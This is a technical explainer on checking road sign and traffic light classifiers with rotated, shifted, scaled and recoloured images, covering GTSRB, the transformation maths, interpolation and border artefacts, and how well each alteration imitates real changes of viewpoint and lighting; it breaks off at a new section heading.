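# Testing road scene image classifiers with affine and colour transformations

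## What a transformation check asks of a road scene classifier

A transformation check tests a trained image classifier on altered copies of images with known labels. The tester rotates, shifts, scales, shears or recolours the copies, runs the classifier on them and counts how often its answers stay correct. The method appeals mainly because it saves time and effort. Photographing and labelling every road sign from every angle and in every light is infeasible, but altering existing photographs takes seconds.

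The alterations are of two kinds. Affine transformations move pixels but keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. They include rotation, translation (a shift), scaling, shear (a slant) and their combinations. Colour transformations leave each pixel in place and change its value, for instance its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. Developers also train models on images altered in the same ways, and it is far from obvious that this training, or a good score on the test, carries over to real viewpoints and lighting that are new to the model.

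### The classifier and its place in the car

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

In a car, the classifier usually receives a small crop of the camera frame, after a detector has found the sign or traffic light. For example, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_classifier*, a package in an open-source driving system, takes a cropped traffic light and returns a colour and a shape. Its developers fine-tuned and tested two networks for vehicle signals on 83,400 images of Japanese lights from one company. The networks score 99.76% and 99.81% on the 10,000 images set aside for the final test. When a crop looks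 backlit, the package discards the network's answer and returns "UNKNOWN".

This division of labour limits what a check on the classifier can find. Apollo, a second open driving system, computes a traffic light's position from the map. Its documentation, *Traffic Light Perception*, warns that this position is not completely reliable, so the software searches a larger region around it for the light. If the search goes wrong, the classifier gets a badly placed crop or none. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, found that the detector was the bottleneck on dark rural roads. Once the detector had found a sign, the classifier reliably gave the correct label, however dark the scene. A transformation check on that classifier alone would have missed the problem.

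Cars also use other kinds of vision models. A segmentation model labels every pixel of the frame as road, kerb, pedestrian and so on, and a steering model uses the frame to output an angle for the wheel. Both are harder to check by altering images, because the right answer can change with the image. Rotating a street scene also rotates the correct pixel labels, and shifting it sideways may change the correct steering angle. The method is simplest for a classifier, because the right answer for a slightly rotated stop sign is still "stop".

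### GTSRB, and what 99% accuracy covers

Much of the work on sign classifiers uses a single data set, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). To make it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) drove around Germany in March, October and November 2010 with one model of camera, recorded about ten hours of daytime video, and cut out the signs. Because a passing car films each sign many times, they kept 30 evenly spaced images of each physical sign. They also dropped signs and classes with too few examples, which left some 51,800 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) gives the split that most later work uses, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing.

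Each image holds one sign with a border of about 10% around it, and the sign is not always centred, according to the data set's official page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*. Copies of the data differ. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts one with only 26,640 training images, so two models with accuracies reported "on GTSRB" may have been trained on quite different numbers of images.

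Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. It has long been very high on GTSRB. In the 2011 competition, a committee of neural networks reached 99.46%, or about 68 mistakes in 12,630 images. The best human scored 99.22%.

Stallkamp and colleagues put all 30 images of each physical sign into the same set, so no model was tested on a sign it had seen in training. But the training and test images all came from the same camera model, country and three-month period, and all were taken in daylight. The 99.46% therefore measures performance on new signs under the conditions seen in training. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) state the assumption behind any such figure, that the training and test images are representative of the problem the model will face in use. A difference between the training images and those the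 model receives in use is a distribution shift, and a test set drawn from the same recordings as the training set cannot show how such a shift will affect the model.

GTSRB itself contains hints of the damage. More than 15% of the winning committee's errors came from a single physical sign, a yellow diamond, in frames where overexposure had washed out its centre. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) split the ten largest GTSRB classes into dark and bright images to study the shift between them, and ordinary classifiers scored only around 50%. The text describes the dark images as taken at night, which cannot be right if Stallkamp and colleagues recorded only by day. So the result is about dim daytime images, and performance could be worse in real night driving.

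A larger comparison found a similar but weaker effect. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 19 models on signs from many countries, excluding GTSRB and all other German images, and then tested them on GTSRB. The models scored between 90% and 95%. Even the best made roughly nine times as many errors as the 2011 committee, which had trained on German signs. Differences in viewpoint and light explain only part of that gap, because sign designs also vary between countries and these models had to choose among 454 labels instead of 43.

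### The same operation in training and in testing

Augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images, was already routine in the 2011 competition. One team made its training set five times larger by adding copies with small random changes of position, angle and scale. The winners applied new random changes of the same kinds each time an image passed through the network, so the network never trained on exactly the same image twice.

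Developers have to choose the changes carefully. Tabernik and Skočaj (2019), in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, measured how far the signs in their training photographs were turned and how bright they were, then drew artificial changes from the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues restrict rotations and flips class by class so that each sign keeps its meaning. Autoware Foundation's sample recipe mirrors half of its training images left to right, which is harmless for plain red, yellow and green lights but would turn a left arrow into a right arrow.

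A transformation check can use the same code that alters images for training. Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on GTSRB with random crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and small colour changes, and later tested those networks with rotations and colour changes. Training uses the network's error on an altered image to adjust its weights, while a check keeps the weights fixed and counts the errors.

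Training augmentation and transformation testing use the same operations, so the terms are often confused. The Hugging Face copy of GTSRB includes seven extra test sets with added noise, blur, contrast changes and similar alterations, which its description calls "augmentations" although they are meant for testing. Zhao and colleagues added altered copies to their whole collection before dividing it into training and test sets. They kept each copy on the same side of the split as its original, which prevents leakage, but their main test set still mixes untouched photographs with transformed ones, so accuracy on it is not strictly clean accuracy.

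### One stop sign from start to finish

To test a classifier on a stop sign from the GTSRB test set, the tester first runs it on the unaltered crop. If the classifier answers "stop", the tester can then check whether rotating the image changes the answer. If it answers anything else, the image already counts against clean accuracy and there is little point in rotating it.

Next the tester fixes a range, the set of parameter values that the check allows. Here the range covers rotations from -15 to +15 degrees and brightness from half to one and a half times the original. A person shown any picture in that range should still see a stop sign. Transformations that leave the original label correct are called label-preserving. Without that property, the check might mark a correct answer as wrong.

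Seven angles, spaced five degrees apart, and five brightness levels make 35 combinations. One is the original image, which leaves 34 altered copies. The tester scales each copy to the size the network expects (32 by 32 pixels for the smaller of Berghoff and colleagues' two networks), runs the network and compares its output with the correct label, "stop". Suppose the network classifies 33 copies correctly but labels the darkest copy at +15 degrees "no entry".

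How much the one misclassified copy matters depends on the score. Average-case accuracy, the accuracy over transformations drawn at random from the range, would be about 97% for this sign if the 34 copies are a fair sample. But the sign fails under the robustness score, which is the share of correctly classified test images that stay correctly classified under every tested transformation in the range. The tester then repeats the procedure for the rest of the test set, making 429,420 altered copies for all 12,630 images.

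Test-time augmentation and test-time adaptation also involve altered or unfamiliar images while the model is in use, but neither is a check. Test-time augmentation runs the model on several altered copies of an incoming image and averages the scores into one answer. For the stop sign, the 33 good answers would probably outweigh the bad one. That may be useful in a car, but it hides the failure that a check is meant to find. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, typically from unlabelled incoming images. If a car's software uses either technique, the tester has to run the complete procedure on every altered image, because results for the fixed model alone describe a different system.

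### How the check developed

Augmentation was already a training habit when two separate communities began testing models systematically with altered images. From 2017 on, software engineers built tools such as DeepTest to test driving models. By 2018, Ben Braiek and Khomh could review a body of work that adapted ideas from ordinary software testing to machine learning. One of these ideas was property-based testing, which checks that a program obeys a general rule over many generated inputs.

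Vision researchers meanwhile built benchmarks of damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage at five severities to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. Brightness and contrast are among the 15; the rest are mostly noise, blur, weather and compression. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that ImageNet-C contains no translations or rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich had put those, along with tilt and scale, into a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures whether a model's answer flips from one frame to the next as the change builds up. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every frame therefore does well on it. In 2021,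 Berghoff and colleagues combined geometric and colour changes in one check on traffic signs.

### Three questions behind one score

A result such as "95% under rotation" could be the answer to any of three questions, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

A transformation check can test whether a model withstands the transformations it was trained on. The rotation results of Berghoff and colleagues are an example, since their networks were trained on rotated signs. A good score on such a test is useful because it shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the model can handle transformations it wasn't trained on.

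A transformation check can also test whether the classifier withstands transformations that were absent from its training. The same two networks were also tested with shear and added noise, which their augmentation recipe did not include. Berghoff and colleagues observed that the networks' weak spots matched, at least partly, what training had left out. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted their benchmark to test only unfamiliar transformations, so they discouraged training on its corruptions and asked anyone who did so to declare it. They still allowed ordinary cropping, though they conceded that it overlaps with translation. In practice, such overlap often makes it hard to separate trained transformations from new ones, and a tester who does not know the augmentation recipe cannot separate them at all.

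Altering old photographs cannot show whether a model withstands real changes of viewpoint and light, because every copy keeps the camera, weather and position of the original. Testing this directly requires new photographs. An intermediate option is to render signs by computer. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) did this for 211 German sign classes with physically correct, adjustable lighting, but someone then has to show that the rendered signs resemble real ones. The thesis behind *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) used changes of brightness, orientation and affine geometry in training, and advised spreading them evenly over the classes so that no class would dominate under one condition. However, the paper does not claim that the results hold for other cameras, regions or weather.

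## How the transformations are computed and what real changes they imitate

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a column number, a row number and a value each for red, green and blue. A few lines of code can rearrange the pixels or change their colour values. Moving a real camera or changing real light has less regular effects, which the altered copies only partly match.

### The matrices

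Six numbers define any affine transformation. Arranged in a matrix of two rows and three columns, they turn a pixel's old position (x, y) into a new one (x′, y′):

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} m_1 & m_2 & m_3 \\ m_4 & m_5 & m_6 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplied out, the new column is $m_1x + m_2y + m_3$ and the new row is $m_4x + m_5y + m_6$. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest to check steering models, list the matrices for the four basic operations:

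$$\text{translation} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{scaling} \begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

$$\text{shear} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & k_x & 0 \\ k_y & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{rotation} \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Translation moves every pixel by a fixed number of columns and rows. Scaling multiplies distances by $s_x$ horizontally and $s_y$ vertically. A horizontal shear of $k_x = 0.2$ shifts each row sideways by a fifth of its row number, so vertical edges lean. The matrix changes pixel positions but not the stored pixel values, although Tian and colleagues loosely describe the operation as a product of the image and the matrix.

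Image software usually puts the origin in the top-left corner, so the matrix above, applied as written, rotates the picture about that corner. In a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, a 15 degree rotation about the corner moves the middle of the picture by almost 6 pixels, so the test is partly a translation test. Testers normally want a rotation about the centre, which requires suitable values of $m_3$ and $m_6$.

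Counting rows downwards also means that a positive angle in this matrix turns the picture clockwise. The rotation function in OpenCV, a common open-source image library, uses the opposite sign, so +15 degrees in this matrix is -15 degrees in OpenCV. The sign does not matter for a range of angles symmetric about zero, but DeepTest rotated images by 3 to 30 degrees in one direction only, so anyone repeating its rotations has to know which direction.

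### From a matrix to an altered image

OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* describes the usual way to warp an image. The software inverts the transformation and, for each pixel in the output image, computes the position in the original that its value should come from. Moving each original pixel to its new position instead would leave holes where no pixel lands. The manual for the pre-release version of OpenCV 5 keeps the same procedure.

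Take the 32 by 32 crop again, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 31 and the centre at (15.5, 15.5). The tester wants it turned 15 degrees counter-clockwise. Consider the output pixel in column 26, row 16, which lies 10.5 pixels to the right of the centre and 0.5 below it. Turning that position back by 15 degrees gives

$$x = 15.5 + 10.5\cos 15^\circ - 0.5\sin 15^\circ = 25.51$$

$$y = 15.5 + 10.5\sin 15^\circ + 0.5\cos 15^\circ = 18.70$$

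There is no pixel at column 25.51, row 18.70, so the software has to make up a value from the pixels around it. This step is interpolation. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies the closest pixel, here column 26, row 19. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the position lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left column to the right one, and $b$ of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the new value is

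$$(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{\text{upper left}} + a(1-b)\,p_{\text{upper right}} + (1-a)\,b\,p_{\text{lower left}} + ab\,p_{\text{lower right}}$$

Here $a$ is 0.51 and $b$ is 0.70. Suppose the position falls on the edge of a letter, with both upper pixels at a light 200 and both lower ones at a dark 40. Bilinear interpolation gives 88, which none of the four pixels had, while nearest-neighbour interpolation gives 40.

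Some output pixels have no source in the original image. For the top-left pixel of the turned crop, the same calculation gives column 4.54, row -3.48, which is above the top edge of the original. By default, OpenCV fills such pixels with a constant value of 0, which is black, but it can also repeat the edge pixels or mirror the picture at the border.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the viewpoint

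Rotating a square image by 15 degrees leaves black triangles in its four corners that cover about 10% of the image. At 30 degrees they cover about 15%. Photographs of road signs do not contain black triangles of that size, so a classifier that fails on a rotated image may be failing because of the corners rather than the rotation.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) examined a related concern, that warping pushes useful parts of the picture out of the frame. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size, and filled the gaps with black. They tested on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the experiment, training and testing models on images placed on a larger black canvas so that nothing could leave the frame.

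On the black canvas, random rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 46.6% on ImageNet, so lost content cannot be the main explanation. The treatment of the border did change the size of the drop, but not in a consistent direction. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 32 points without the canvas and 22 with it, while on ImageNet it fell by 13 points without the canvas and 27 with it.

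Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the gaps by mirroring the image. Models trained with one kind of fill and tested with the other lost significant accuracy. A model trained with a randomly chosen fill for each image roughly matched the better of the two. If the developers' augmentation code mirrored the borders and a tester fills them with black, the tester is therefore measuring the effect of that mismatch as well as the rotation.

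The safest fix is to avoid fill altogether. The tester can rotate the whole crop and keep only a central square of real pixels, which for a 15 degree rotation has 82% of the original side length. The unrotated image needs the same cut, or the sign will appear at different sizes in the two versions. GTSRB images have a margin of about 10% around the sign, so this cut runs roughly along the sign's edge, and larger angles need a wider crop from the camera frame.

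Interpolation causes a less visible problem, because averaging neighbouring pixels blurs the picture. Shifting an image by exactly one pixel copies every value unchanged, but shifting it by half a pixel turns a black line one pixel wide on a white background into two grey columns. Almost every rotated copy contains some of this blur, while the original contains none. If accuracy falls sharply between 0 and 1 degree and then hardly changes up to 10 degrees, the cause is more likely to be blur than angle.

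Shrinking an image with bilinear interpolation can produce jagged edges and false patterns, because the method computes each output pixel from only four input pixels and skips the rest. OpenCV recommends averaging over areas for shrinking, and bilinear or bicubic interpolation for enlarging.

The errors also build up when a tester applies transformations one after another. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a different result from rotating it by 15, because of interpolation and rounding, and rotating an image back by the same angle does not restore the original. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) addresses this problem in order to prove mathematically that a classifier's answer stays the same under rotation, and much of its method consists of bounding the error. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing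 over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) reports the same problem with repeated scaling. The average error on CIFAR-10 images was too large for its method to handle at a satisfactory accuracy, and shrinking was harder to handle than enlarging, which is in theory reversible.

A tester can avoid repeated interpolation by multiplying the matrices together and warping the original image once with the product. Adding a third row (0, 0, 1) to each matrix makes it square, which allows the multiplication.

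The order of multiplication still matters. Engstrom and colleagues rotated each image about its centre and then shifted it. With a 30 degree rotation and a sideways shift of 24 pixels, their limits for ImageNet, this moves the centre of the image 24 pixels sideways. Shifting first and then rotating about the original centre moves it about 21 pixels sideways and 12 pixels up or down. Two laboratories that report the same ranges can therefore test different images if they apply the steps in a different order.

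To help separate the effect of the angle from the damage done by image processing, a tester can turn the image by 15 degrees, turn it back and run the classifier on the result. The sign is upright again, but the picture has lost its corners and been interpolated twice, which makes it blurrier than a normal rotated copy, which is interpolated only once. If the classifier gets this picture wrong, its failure at 15 degrees is weak evidence that it has trouble with rotation.

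### A flat sign seen from the side

Image software often uses affine maps to correct distortions caused by the camera angle. Tian and colleagues reasoned that applying these maps in reverse could simulate different camera perspectives. How well this works depends on the distance and on what is in the picture.

In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

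$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

measured in pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length, also in pixels. Dividing by Z makes near things look larger than far things. An affine map only multiplies and adds, so it has no way of reproducing that division exactly.

For a small, distant object, the perspective division hardly matters. For example, if a flat sign 0.6 m wide is centred 10 m from the camera and turned 40 degrees away from it, its edges are 9.81 m and 10.19 m from the camera. The nearer edge looks about 4% taller, a difference of about one pixel when the sign is about 26 pixels high in a 32 pixel crop. The turn mainly makes the sign look narrower, at 77% of its full width (the cosine of 40 degrees). An affine map with $s_x = 0.77$ and $s_y = 1$ imitates this very well.

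At 2 m, the sign's near and far edges are 1.81 m and 2.19 m away, and their heights in the image differ by 21%, or more than 5 pixels in the same crop. The sign looks like a trapezium, but an affine map can only turn a rectangle into a parallelogram, so the error is visible. But a car needs to recognise most signs long before it is 2 m away, so the approximation is good at the distances that matter most.

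To imitate a sign seen from the side, a test needs affine maps with separate horizontal and vertical scale factors, plus shear if the sign also tilts. Rotating the image or enlarging it equally in both directions does not make a sign narrower relative to its height. Engstrom and colleagues used only rotation and translation, so their range includes no side views.

### Turning the camera

A homography is the more general map that a change of perspective calls for. It uses a matrix of three rows and three columns and includes a division:

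$$x' = \frac{h_{11}x + h_{12}y + h_{13}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}, \qquad y' = \frac{h_{21}x + h_{22}y + h_{23}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}$$

A homography keeps straight lines straight, but it can make parallel lines converge, as the edges of a road do towards the horizon. When $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are both zero, the denominator is the same everywhere and the homography is an affine map. Three pairs of matching points determine an affine map, and four determine a homography.

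A homography gives the exact result for a flat surface, however the camera moves. *Driving among Flatmobiles* (2020), a study of path planning from a single camera, uses a homography to convert between the camera image and a bird's-eye grid of the road, which works because roads are nearly flat. For a sign at close range, a homography also produces the trapezium that an affine map cannot produce.

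The other situation is a camera that turns without changing its position. A pixel fixes the direction from which light arrived and contains no information about distance. When the camera turns, all directions change by the same rotation R, however far away the objects are, and the result is the homography

$$H = K R K^{-1}$$

where K is a matrix holding the focal length and the position of the image centre. Read from right to left, the formula turns pixels into directions, rotates the directions and turns them back into pixels. OpenCV has a function that builds the necessary map from K and R.

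A homography is needed mainly for wide images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera 10 degrees to the left moves a point in the middle of the frame 176 pixels to the right. A point 500 pixels right of the middle moves 242 pixels. Across a sign 60 pixels wide near the middle, the movement varies by less than 2 pixels, so a translation is close enough.

The rotation in a standard check matches only one kind of camera movement, a roll about the line of sight. A camera fixed to a car on an ordinary road rarely rolls by 15 degrees, but a knocked signpost can easily lean that far, so rotation probably imitates crooked signs better than moving cameras.

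### Moving the camera

When the camera changes position, near objects shift more in the image than distant ones, an effect called parallax. A sideways move of $t$ metres shifts an object $Z$ metres away by $f t / Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a move of 0.5 m, an object 5 m away shifts by 100 pixels and one 50 m away by 10.

No single affine map can reproduce the effect of moving the camera sideways in a street scene, because an affine map shifts each pixel according to its position in the image, while the real shift also depends on distance. A lamp post 5 m away and a wall 50 m away can occupy neighbouring pixels, but a camera move that shifts the post by 100 pixels shifts the wall by only 10. A homography fails for the same reason. Even if every distance were known, the original image would lack some of the pixels needed, because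 the post hid a strip of wall that comes into view after the move.

The road surface is an exception. If the ground is flat and the camera level, a horizontal shear exactly reproduces how the road shifts in the image when the camera moves sideways, because patches of road lower in the image are nearer to the camera and shift in proportion to their distance below the horizon. If a camera 1.5 m above the road moves 0.5 m to the side, each row of the road shifts by a third of its distance below the horizon.

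*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) used a similar simplification for its steering system, DAVE-2. The developers needed views from positions between their three cameras and from cameras turned to other angles, but they lacked the three-dimensional data to calculate these views exactly. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This worked on flat terrain but distorted cars, poles, trees and buildings.

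The whole lamp post, for example, should shift by 100 pixels. Under the flat-ground assumption, its foot shifts by that amount, but the shift decreases with height and reaches zero at the height of the camera, so the post leans. A sign mounted above that height does not move at all. A tester who used this method on full frames would get convincing road markings but badly placed signs.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later system that aims only to make images from cameras mounted in slightly different places look as if they came from one standard position. The conversion cannot be perfect, because parts of the road are visible from one position and hidden from another. The discrepancies in the road are small beyond a few metres ahead of the vehicle. The processing also cuts off the sky.

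A crop that contains little besides the sign avoids most of these problems, since all of the sign is at nearly the same distance. But the background can still shift relative to the sign. Suppose the camera moves 0.5 m sideways while a sign is 10 m away and some trees behind it are 50 m away. The sign shifts by 50 pixels and the trees by 10. The detector follows the sign, so in the new crop the trees have shifted 40 pixels relative to a sign only 60 pixels wide, which leaves the sign with a largely different background. An affine transformation instead moves the sign and background together. A classifier that relies on the background could therefore pass the check and still make mistakes on the road.

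Enlarging an image only partly imitates moving closer, because it adds no detail. When a car halves its distance to a sign, the sign covers twice as many pixels in each direction and small print may become readable. Shrinking a sharp photograph imitates distance better, because it averages neighbouring pixels much as a sensor averages the light that falls on each pixel, though haze and camera shake may blur a distant sign further.

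An affine change to a whole driving frame can also alter the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 kinds of image alteration in earlier work and kept 32 for their tests. They left out shear, rotation and mirroring, partly for this reason and partly because they can push parts of the scene out of the frame. For the model that labels every pixel, they excluded all affine transformations.

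### The colour formulas

The formulas are simplest with stored values between 0 and 1, where 0 is black and 1 is the maximum. In 8-bit images the values run from 0 to 255, so the software divides by 255 first. In the table, $p$ is the old value of one colour channel, and "clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

| Adjustment | New value | Setting with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | clip($\alpha p$) | $\alpha = 1$ |
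| Bias | clip($p + \beta$) | $\beta = 0$ |
| Contrast about the mean | clip($c p + (1-c)\,m$), where $m$ is the mean grey of the whole image | $c = 1$ |
| Gamma | $p^{\gamma}$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
| Saturation | clip($s p + (1-s)\,g$), where $g$ is the grey level of the same pixel | $s = 1$ |
| Hue | convert to hue, saturation and value; add $h$ to the hue; convert back | $h = 0$ |

The grey level of a pixel is a weighted sum of its channels, roughly 0.30 red + 0.59 green + 0.11 blue. Hue is a position on a colour circle, so adding a third of a turn changes red to green.

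Gain and bias can be combined as clip($\alpha p + \beta$). Tian and colleagues use the gain to change contrast and the bias to change brightness. All the settings they list lighten the image, with gains from 1.2 to 3.0 and biases from 10 to 100 on the 8-bit scale, so they did not use these two transformations to test their steering models on darker roads.

Image libraries use the same names for different formulas. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, "brightness" multiplies pixel values (a gain) and "contrast" blends the picture with its mean grey. Kornia's *Adjustment*, the documentation of another library, defines "brightness" as adding a constant (a bias) and "contrast" as a gain, and offers the alternative versions under longer names. A brightness setting of 1.5 makes a picture moderately lighter in torchvision, but Kornia's basic function adds 1.5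 to pixel values that cannot exceed 1, so the whole picture turns white.

Libraries also differ in how they adjust saturation. A sign-red pixel with the values (180, 40, 50) has a grey level of about 83, so removing all colour with torchvision turns it dark grey. Kornia's basic function turns it light grey, because it sets all three channels to the largest value, 180. For a check to be repeatable, a report has to give the formula or the exact function along with the range.

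The result of a contrast adjustment also depends on whether the tester crops before or after adjusting, because the adjustment uses the mean grey of whichever image is being adjusted. If the tester adjusts the full camera frame and then cuts out the sign, a bright sky raises the mean. If the tester cuts out the sign first, the mean comes only from the crop, so the same setting gives the sign different pixel values.

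Clipping destroys information because it replaces every value above the maximum with the maximum. Tian and colleagues cite a fatal crash, reported in July 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Suppose the truck has a stored value of 220 and the sky 240. A gain of 1.2 pushes both above the maximum of 255, so both become 255 and the boundary between them disappears. Real overexposure has much the same effect. No later darkening can bring the boundary back, so a gain of 1.2 followed by a gain of 1/1.2 does not restore the picture. Gamma avoids this particular loss because, on a scale from 0 to 1, it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and moves only the values in between.

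### Half the light is not half the stored value

Stored values are not proportional to light. Most image files use an encoding that devotes more of the available levels to dark tones, where people notice small differences. The usual standard is sRGB. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula for converting a stored value $c$ into an amount of light $L$ (for $c$ above 0.04045), and the registry of the International Color Consortium gives the reverse:

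$$L = \left(\frac{c + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}, \qquad c = 1.055\,L^{1/2.4} - 0.055$$

The darkest values follow a straight line, which doesn't affect this example. A mid-grey pixel is stored as 128. Dividing by 255 gives 0.502, which the first formula converts to 0.216, or about 22% of the maximum light. Half of that light is 0.108, which the second formula converts to 0.362, or 92 on the 8-bit scale.

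Halving the light thus takes the pixel from 128 to about 92, while halving the stored value takes it to 64, which corresponds to 24% of the original light. The stop sign check described earlier varies brightness from half to one and a half times the original. For a mid-grey pixel, this covers a wider range of light than of stored values, from roughly a quarter of the original light to 2.4 times as much.

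The difference affects the choice of formula as well as the range. Here are three stored values after the light is halved, compared with some simple adjustments:

| Original value | Half the light | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.72 | Bias of -36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 29 | 4 |
| 128 | 92 | 64 | 92 | 92 |
| 200 | 146 | 100 | 144 | 164 |

A gain of 0.72 comes close to the real effect at all three levels. The bias matches it at 128 but makes dark areas almost black and leaves light areas too light. A gain therefore imitates an even change of illumination reasonably well if the tester chooses its strength correctly, but a bias imitates it poorly.

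The torchvision brightness function multiplies the stored values directly. To halve the light exactly, a tester can convert the image to amounts of light with the first formula, multiply by 0.5 and convert back. This assumes the camera's files follow sRGB; a camera with its own tone curve needs its own conversion.

Even the exact formula cannot recover highlights that the camera lost, as in the overexposed yellow diamond in GTSRB. If the centre of the sign is at 255 in all channels, simulating half the light turns it a uniform grey of about 188, whereas a camera photographing the same sign in weaker sunlight would have recorded yellow.

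### Light that does not change evenly

Every formula above applies one rule to the whole picture. Outdoor light rarely changes that way.

The gain and bias in DeepTest apply evenly across the image and have no direction, so they cannot reproduce local effects such as shadows and glare. If a shadow halves the light on part of a sign, white paint there drops from 255 to 188 while the rest stays at 255, leaving an edge that is not part of the sign's design. No global adjustment can create this edge. Glare occurs when low sun scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen and lays a bright veil over part of the frame. A positive bias resembles this veil but covers the whole frame evenly. Tian and colleagues mention a test car that crashed in a 2014 competition organised by Hyundai after its sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians. The account they quote blames rain, the angle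 of the car and the direction of the sun.

Global darkening can misrepresent how a road sign looks at night. Road signs generally have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source. The car's headlights are close to its camera, so the sign may be the brightest thing in an otherwise black picture, sometimes bright enough to wash out. Darkening a daytime photograph dims the sign and its surroundings by the same factor. A classifier can therefore do well on such copies without ever having been shown a bright sign on a black background.

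In dim light, a camera with automatic exposure collects light for longer and amplifies the signal, so a photograph taken at dusk may be almost as bright on average as one taken at noon. However, longer exposures blur moving objects, and amplification makes noise visible. Part of that noise is unavoidable because light arrives in separate photons, and when the light falls to a quarter, this noise doubles relative to the signal. Darkening a clean daytime photograph by calculation adds no noise, and it produces the kind of dark image that automatic exposure is designed to prevent.

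Adjusting the hue does not imitate coloured light either. The orange light of a sunset or a sodium lamp tints everything, including white paint. A hue shift changes the red border of a sign but leaves white, grey and black unchanged, because they have no hue. Applying separate gains to the red, green and blue channels imitates coloured light much more closely. Lambertenghi and colleagues list white balance, which adjusts colour intensities so that white areas look white, as a separate alteration.

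The same benchmark groups brightness and contrast with snow and fog as weather effects, and describes the brightness change as a simulation of different lighting. It also acknowledges that many common alterations do not represent the natural changes that occur in driving. Both statements are fair for brightness, because a well-chosen gain closely imitates thin cloud passing over an evenly lit sign when the camera's exposure is fixed, but imitates night poorly.

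### Each transformation and its real counterpart

| Transformation | Real change it imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A badly centred crop; a small turn of the camera | Parallax; background that the move hides or uncovers |
| Equal scaling in both directions | A sign nearer or farther away; a looser or tighter crop | Extra detail at close range; haze and shake at long range |
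| Unequal scaling | A distant flat sign seen from the side | The taller near edge at close range; changed reflections |
| Shear | A tilted sign seen from the side; flat road after a sideways camera move | Objects that stand up from the road |
| Rotation | A crooked sign; a camera that rolls about its line of sight | Every other turn of the camera; views from the side |
| Homography | Any turn of the camera; any view of a flat surface | Parallax between objects at different distances |
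| Gain | More or less light, spread evenly, at fixed exposure | Shadows, headlights, reflective signs, noise, automatic exposure |
| Bias | An even veil of stray light (positive values) | The direction and uneven spread of glare |
| Contrast about the mean | Thin haze (lower contrast); harder camera processing (higher contrast) | Haze that thickens with distance |
| Gamma | A different tone curve in the camera | Changes in the light itself; lost highlights |
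| Saturation | Faded paint; different colour processing | Uneven fading; dirt |
| Hue | Some errors in colour processing | Coloured light, which also tints white and grey |

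## Choosing how far an image may be changed

The stop sign check described earlier assumed rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and brightness from half to one and a half times the original. Nothing so far justifies those numbers. A weak classifier can pass if the range is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the check counts mistakes on pictures that have lost their meaning or that no car's camera will ever take.

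### Changes that break the label

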